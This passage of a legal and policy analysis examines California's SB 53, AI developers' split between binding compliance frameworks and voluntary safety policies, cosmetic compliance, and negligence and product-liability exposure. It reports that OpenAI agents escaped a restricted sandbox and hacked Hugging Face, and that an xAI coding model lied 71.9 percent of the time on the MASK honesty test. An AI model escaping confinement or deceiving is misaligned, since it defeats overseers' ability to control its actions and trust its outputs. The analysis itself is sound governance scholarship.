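To meet a reporting duty, a company needs a system for making true statements on time. Guides by the law firms Mintz (2025) and O’Melveny describe much of the work SB 53 creates. For a large developer, it looks roughly like this:

| Event | Task | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report by the release date | The test results behind each summary |
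| Material change to the framework | Publish the new version and the reasons | The old text and the date the change took effect |
| End of each quarter, or another agreed date | Send the state a summary of internal-use risks | A list of models that staff are using |
| Possible safety incident | Decide whether it meets the legal definition, and report it on time if so | When staff learned each fact |
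| Each year | Review the framework | Who reviewed it and what they decided |
| Any public claim about catastrophic risk | Check the claim before anyone makes it | The evidence for it |

The last task is the hardest because executives talk about risk constantly. Suppose a press officer drafts the sentence "Outside experts found no serious weakness in our biological safeguards." Before approving it, someone with access to the test results has to check which model the experts tested, what weaknesses they found, and whether "serious" was their word or the company's.

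Under a due diligence duty, the file must instead show that the company searched for dangers and made a reasonable decision with what it knew. In the earlier example of a model that can hack hospitals, the file would record what the testers tried, which safeguards the staff proposed, what those would have cost, and why executives rejected them. Only engineers with time and authority can produce this evidence, whereas lawyers can run most of a reporting system.

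The work also reaches far beyond the safety team. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest major rewrite of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). To stop users from tricking models into helping with biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had to build filters into its products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a public policy committing it to the goal. He is judging his own employer's work, and he isn't sure the result justified the effort.

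### Why vague promises are safest

A company that must follow its own framework takes a legal risk with every definite statement it includes. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a commitment. The specific version reads: "Before each release, an outside team will spend at least 200 hours trying to defeat our biological-weapons safeguards. We will not release the model if the team obtains working instructions for a dangerous pathogen." The vague version reads: "We work with outside experts, where appropriate, to test our safeguards, and we consider their findings before release."

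| What the developer does | Specific version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the test after 150 hours | Breach | No breach |
| Skips the outside test because the model resembles an older one | Breach | Probably no breach, since it can argue that a test was not appropriate |
| Releases the model after the team obtains working instructions | Breach | No breach if executives considered the finding |
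| Never uses outside experts for any model | Breach | Probably a breach |
| Hires an unskilled team, which works for 200 hours and finds nothing | No breach | No breach |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to explain much caution about wording. A proven breach could do more harm through bad publicity, and it could also help injured people sue. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A victim could argue that SB 53 is such a statute and that a developer broke it by ignoring its own framework. The developer would reply that SB 53 is about transparency, and no court has decided the question.

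xAI's experience shows how a specific promise can embarrass a company. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. In the texts that Zhu compared, the limit was still there in December 2025, but by June 2026 xAI had replaced it with a promise to apply acceptance criteria that include a margin of safety. Outsiders can't check that promise against a number. The texts don't explain the change.

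Microsoft did give a reason for one of its changes. It used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. The February 2026 version promises a discussion at least every twelve months, and Microsoft wrote in its list of changes that it adjusted the schedule to "align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the European Code of Practice call for a yearly review. In this minor change, a legal minimum replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

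The evaluation group METR (2025) published a model framework that marks which passages come from SB 53 and which reflect other requirements or best practice, so developers can see what a fuller plan would add to California's minimum.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the framework would meet its obligations under SB 53 and other regulations, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be. The July 2026 version of the policy keeps this division.

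In version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, which was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of its plans for more dangerous models into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On balance, they would still rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it would not keep.

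SB 53 lets a company weaken its legal framework if it publishes its reasons, so Anthropic could have dropped the pause commitment even if its voluntary policy had been its legal framework. Keeping the two documents separate matters while a promise is in force, because Anthropic can then argue that breaking a promise found only in the voluntary policy does not break its legal framework.

One set of promises did move into Anthropic's binding compliance framework. Zhu found that the older voluntary policy had planned for independent checks of Anthropic's risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and attacks by renowned experts. The compliance framework states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", so the commitment is now legally binding but has lost most of its detail. Anthropic has also withdrawn the first three versions of the framework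 from its host website. Readers can see the framework's list of changes, such as a revision of every set of risk tiers in March 2026, but cannot check the list against the old texts.

Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's monitoring of AI companies, calls the compliance framework much thinner than the voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Karnofsky's account partly supports flexible promises. Under the old policy, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding could have forced a damaging pause, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

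This is a good argument against letting a company decide whether to trigger its own punishment, but a weaker one for leaving dangerous findings without consequences, because a legislature could give the decision to someone outside the company.

### OpenAI's legal minimum

OpenAI adopted a similar division on May 28, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and to provide the public summary that the European Code requires. OpenAI writes that it designed this document to meet "baseline legal requirements".

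The document's firmest commitments are mostly administrative. OpenAI will assess the framework every year, publish reasons for material updates within 30 days, and record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. That record is the kind of evidence a due diligence duty requires. OpenAI promises only that it "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts.

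OpenAI's main safety commitment is that it will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An attorney general would therefore find it hard to prove that the company broke this commitment unless its own staff had concluded that the risk was unacceptable.

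The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the Preparedness Framework, which linked safeguards to a "high" cybersecurity rating. The newer document defines three tiers of hacking ability but does not list the safeguards each tier requires. A watchdog making the same complaint about a new model would have less text to rely on. OpenAI may have had other reasons for this structure, since it also had to satisfy European rules.

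OpenAI also states in the document that it runs models in closed environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. Less than two months later, its agents escaped from such an environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had confined the agents and the confinement failed, so the escape alone does not prove that it broke a promise. An enforcer would have to show that the restrictions differed from those OpenAI had described. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules after an earlier breakout that had lasted months.

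Neither company's voluntary policy is completely outside the law. SB 53's ban on false statements covers any claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including a claim that it follows its voluntary policy. The attorney general could also argue that each company's voluntary policy is part of its legal framework, since SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title. The companies would answer that they have clearly identified which document they mean to be bound by.

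### When compliance becomes a display

In a 1992 article, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that many American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination without specifying what a fair workplace required, by creating visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. These signaled compliance while leaving managers much of their old freedom. She and her colleagues later examined about 1,000 federal court opinions and found that judges had become more willing over time to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

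In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that corporate compliance programs reduced misconduct, but companies could still use them to reduce their legal liability. Shen and colleagues cite a similar criticism, that technology companies engage in "transparency-washing", which means using disclosure to give the illusion of real change.

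Conditions in frontier AI favor this because the standards are vague and each company writes its own. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. A developer could set up a safety committee that reviews every model and never stops one. If judges treated the committee's existence as proof of care, the committee would also protect the company from negligence claims.

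It is harder for a company to comply only for show when someone inside it is responsible for results. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested this in a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces over three decades. Giving particular people or committees responsibility for progress did the most to bring women and Black employees into management, while diversity training did little. An AI safety officer with the power to delay a release should likewise achieve more than a training course for engineers.

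Having to explain a change can also restrain a company. Karnofsky writes that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update. Outsiders can help by refusing to accept a document at face value, as French judges did when they ordered La Poste to improve its plan.

### Suing for negligence or a defective product

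SB 53 leaves older claims for compensation intact. To win a negligence case in the hospital example, the families of the patients who died would have to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The developer had to take care to protect the patients. It would argue that it need not protect strangers from criminals. The families would reply that it created the danger by releasing the model, and that its own tests had made the crime foreseeable.
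- **Breach.** A careful developer would have acted differently, for example by checking customers' identities.
- **Causation.** The model's help was a substantial factor in the deaths. The claim could fail if the criminals could easily have done the same without it. Their conversations with the model might settle this, but the developer holds those records.
- **Damage.** Death and injury count, but lost income alone often does not. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue in negligence for purely financial losses.

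If a cyberattack closed thousands of shops for a week, the losses could reach billions of dollars, and the rule on financial losses could leave most of the owners with no negligence claim.

The families could also sue over a defective product without proving that the developer was careless. Under one California test, once they show that the product's design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But they would first have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The defendants later agreed to settle, so there was no final ruling.

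### How safety documents become evidence

Developers' published documents can help prove several parts of a negligence claim. A risk report can show what the company knew, and competitors' frameworks can show which precautions are customary. A company's own rules can also be evidence of what care requires. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed jurors to consider a police department's driving rules for this purpose, but did not treat every breach as negligence.

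The same documents can help a careful developer. If it can show that it tested for longer than its rivals and fixed the problems it found, a jury is less likely to consider it careless. A vague framework provides no such defense, so negligence law gives companies some reason to be specific. But detailed internal records can provide the same defense without making a public promise, so the safest legal position is probably to publish a vague framework and keep thorough records in private.

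Even the private file is risky, because a court can order the company to hand it over. An engineer's email warning that a safeguard will fail could prompt the company to fix it, but if nobody does, the email could be the best evidence against the company. Managers might therefore tell staff to raise such concerns only by phone, or have lawyers direct the analysis, hoping to keep it confidential. Either would make it harder for colleagues to learn about the danger.

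The law limits this problem in two ways. Deliberately failing to look for an obvious danger can be negligent. And American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, though in California this protection doesn't cover strict product liability. The French court, by contrast, used Yves Rocher's later efforts as evidence against the company.

Congress has gone further for aviation by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, although courts can still admit investigators' factual findings. A state could give AI incident reports similar protection, which would encourage developers to write them frankly. Victims could still prove the underlying facts in other ways, so careless developers could still be held liable.

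### The current suits against OpenAI

None of the main suits against OpenAI had produced a reported judgment on liability by early December 2026.

| Suit | Main claims | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of Adam Raine, August 2025 | Negligence and defective design, after their 16-year-old son's suicide | No reported judgment on liability |
| Florida, June 2026 | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance | No reported judgment; a request to halt new models was pending in November |
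| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Unfair competition by OpenAI and four other developers | No reported ruling |
| California, November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance, after the Hugging Face breach | No reported ruling |

The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week. OpenAI has argued that their son misused ChatGPT and got around its protections. The case therefore depends on the same questions as a due diligence duty, although the court will answer them only after their son's death.

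Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's advertising. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It also objects that advertisements promoting ChatGPT for health care, farming and other tasks did not disclose that the chatbot can be wrong. The complaint names Altman personally, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features to launch and disregarded the danger to human life.

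Plaintiffs are using companies' warnings against them as well as their reassurances, as California has done with OpenAI and the nonprofits have done with Anthropic. If courts accept these arguments, a developer's lawyers will have reason to remove both kinds of statement. Removing unsupported reassurances would do little harm, but the public would lose useful information if companies also stopped warning about real dangers.

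### Europe's new product liability rules

European Union countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, certain property damage or the destruction of personal data, and they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Businesses cannot claim under the directive, so in the hospital case the patients' families might have a claim, but the hospitals would have to rely on other laws.

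The directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Victims may try to use this rule when a developer has violated Article 55 of the AI Act, though it is unclear whether Article 55 counts as such a requirement.

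Careful records protect a company less under these rules than in a negligence case, because even a careful company has to pay for a defect. Most countries will let a manufacturer escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that had found the danger in its own tests could not use that defense.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who sue for negligence must still prove causation under each country's own law.

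### Immunity in return for publication

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning large-scale loss of life or property damage. According to PPC Land, the protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. The protection would end if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, according to BillTrack50.

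A developer would not have to show that its protocol was any good. In the hospital case, the families would have to prove that the developer was reckless, which usually means that it consciously ignored a serious danger. They might succeed, because the developer's own tests had revealed the danger. If it had carelessly run a poor test and found nothing, the families would probably get no compensation.

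The bill met strong opposition. Scott Wisor said that 90 percent of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required developers to publish safety plans and made them liable for certain harms to children. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Illinois instead enacted SB 315 in July. SB 315 gives developers no immunity.

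Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, proposes a narrower version of the same trade. It would protect developers from certain claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model and how it is designed to behave. The bill has not become law. In a separate policy proposal, Anthropic argues that federal AI rules should not displace state common-law claims, such as negligence.

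Immunity would make it safer for companies to publish frank reports, since victims could no longer use them to prove ordinary negligence. But it would also remove much of the companies' financial reason to act on what they report. In the earlier example, the prospect of negligence damages made a $50 million safeguard worthwhile for a company with $8 billion in assets. Under SB 3444, the company would have no such reason to add the safeguard unless a court would consider leaving it out reckless.
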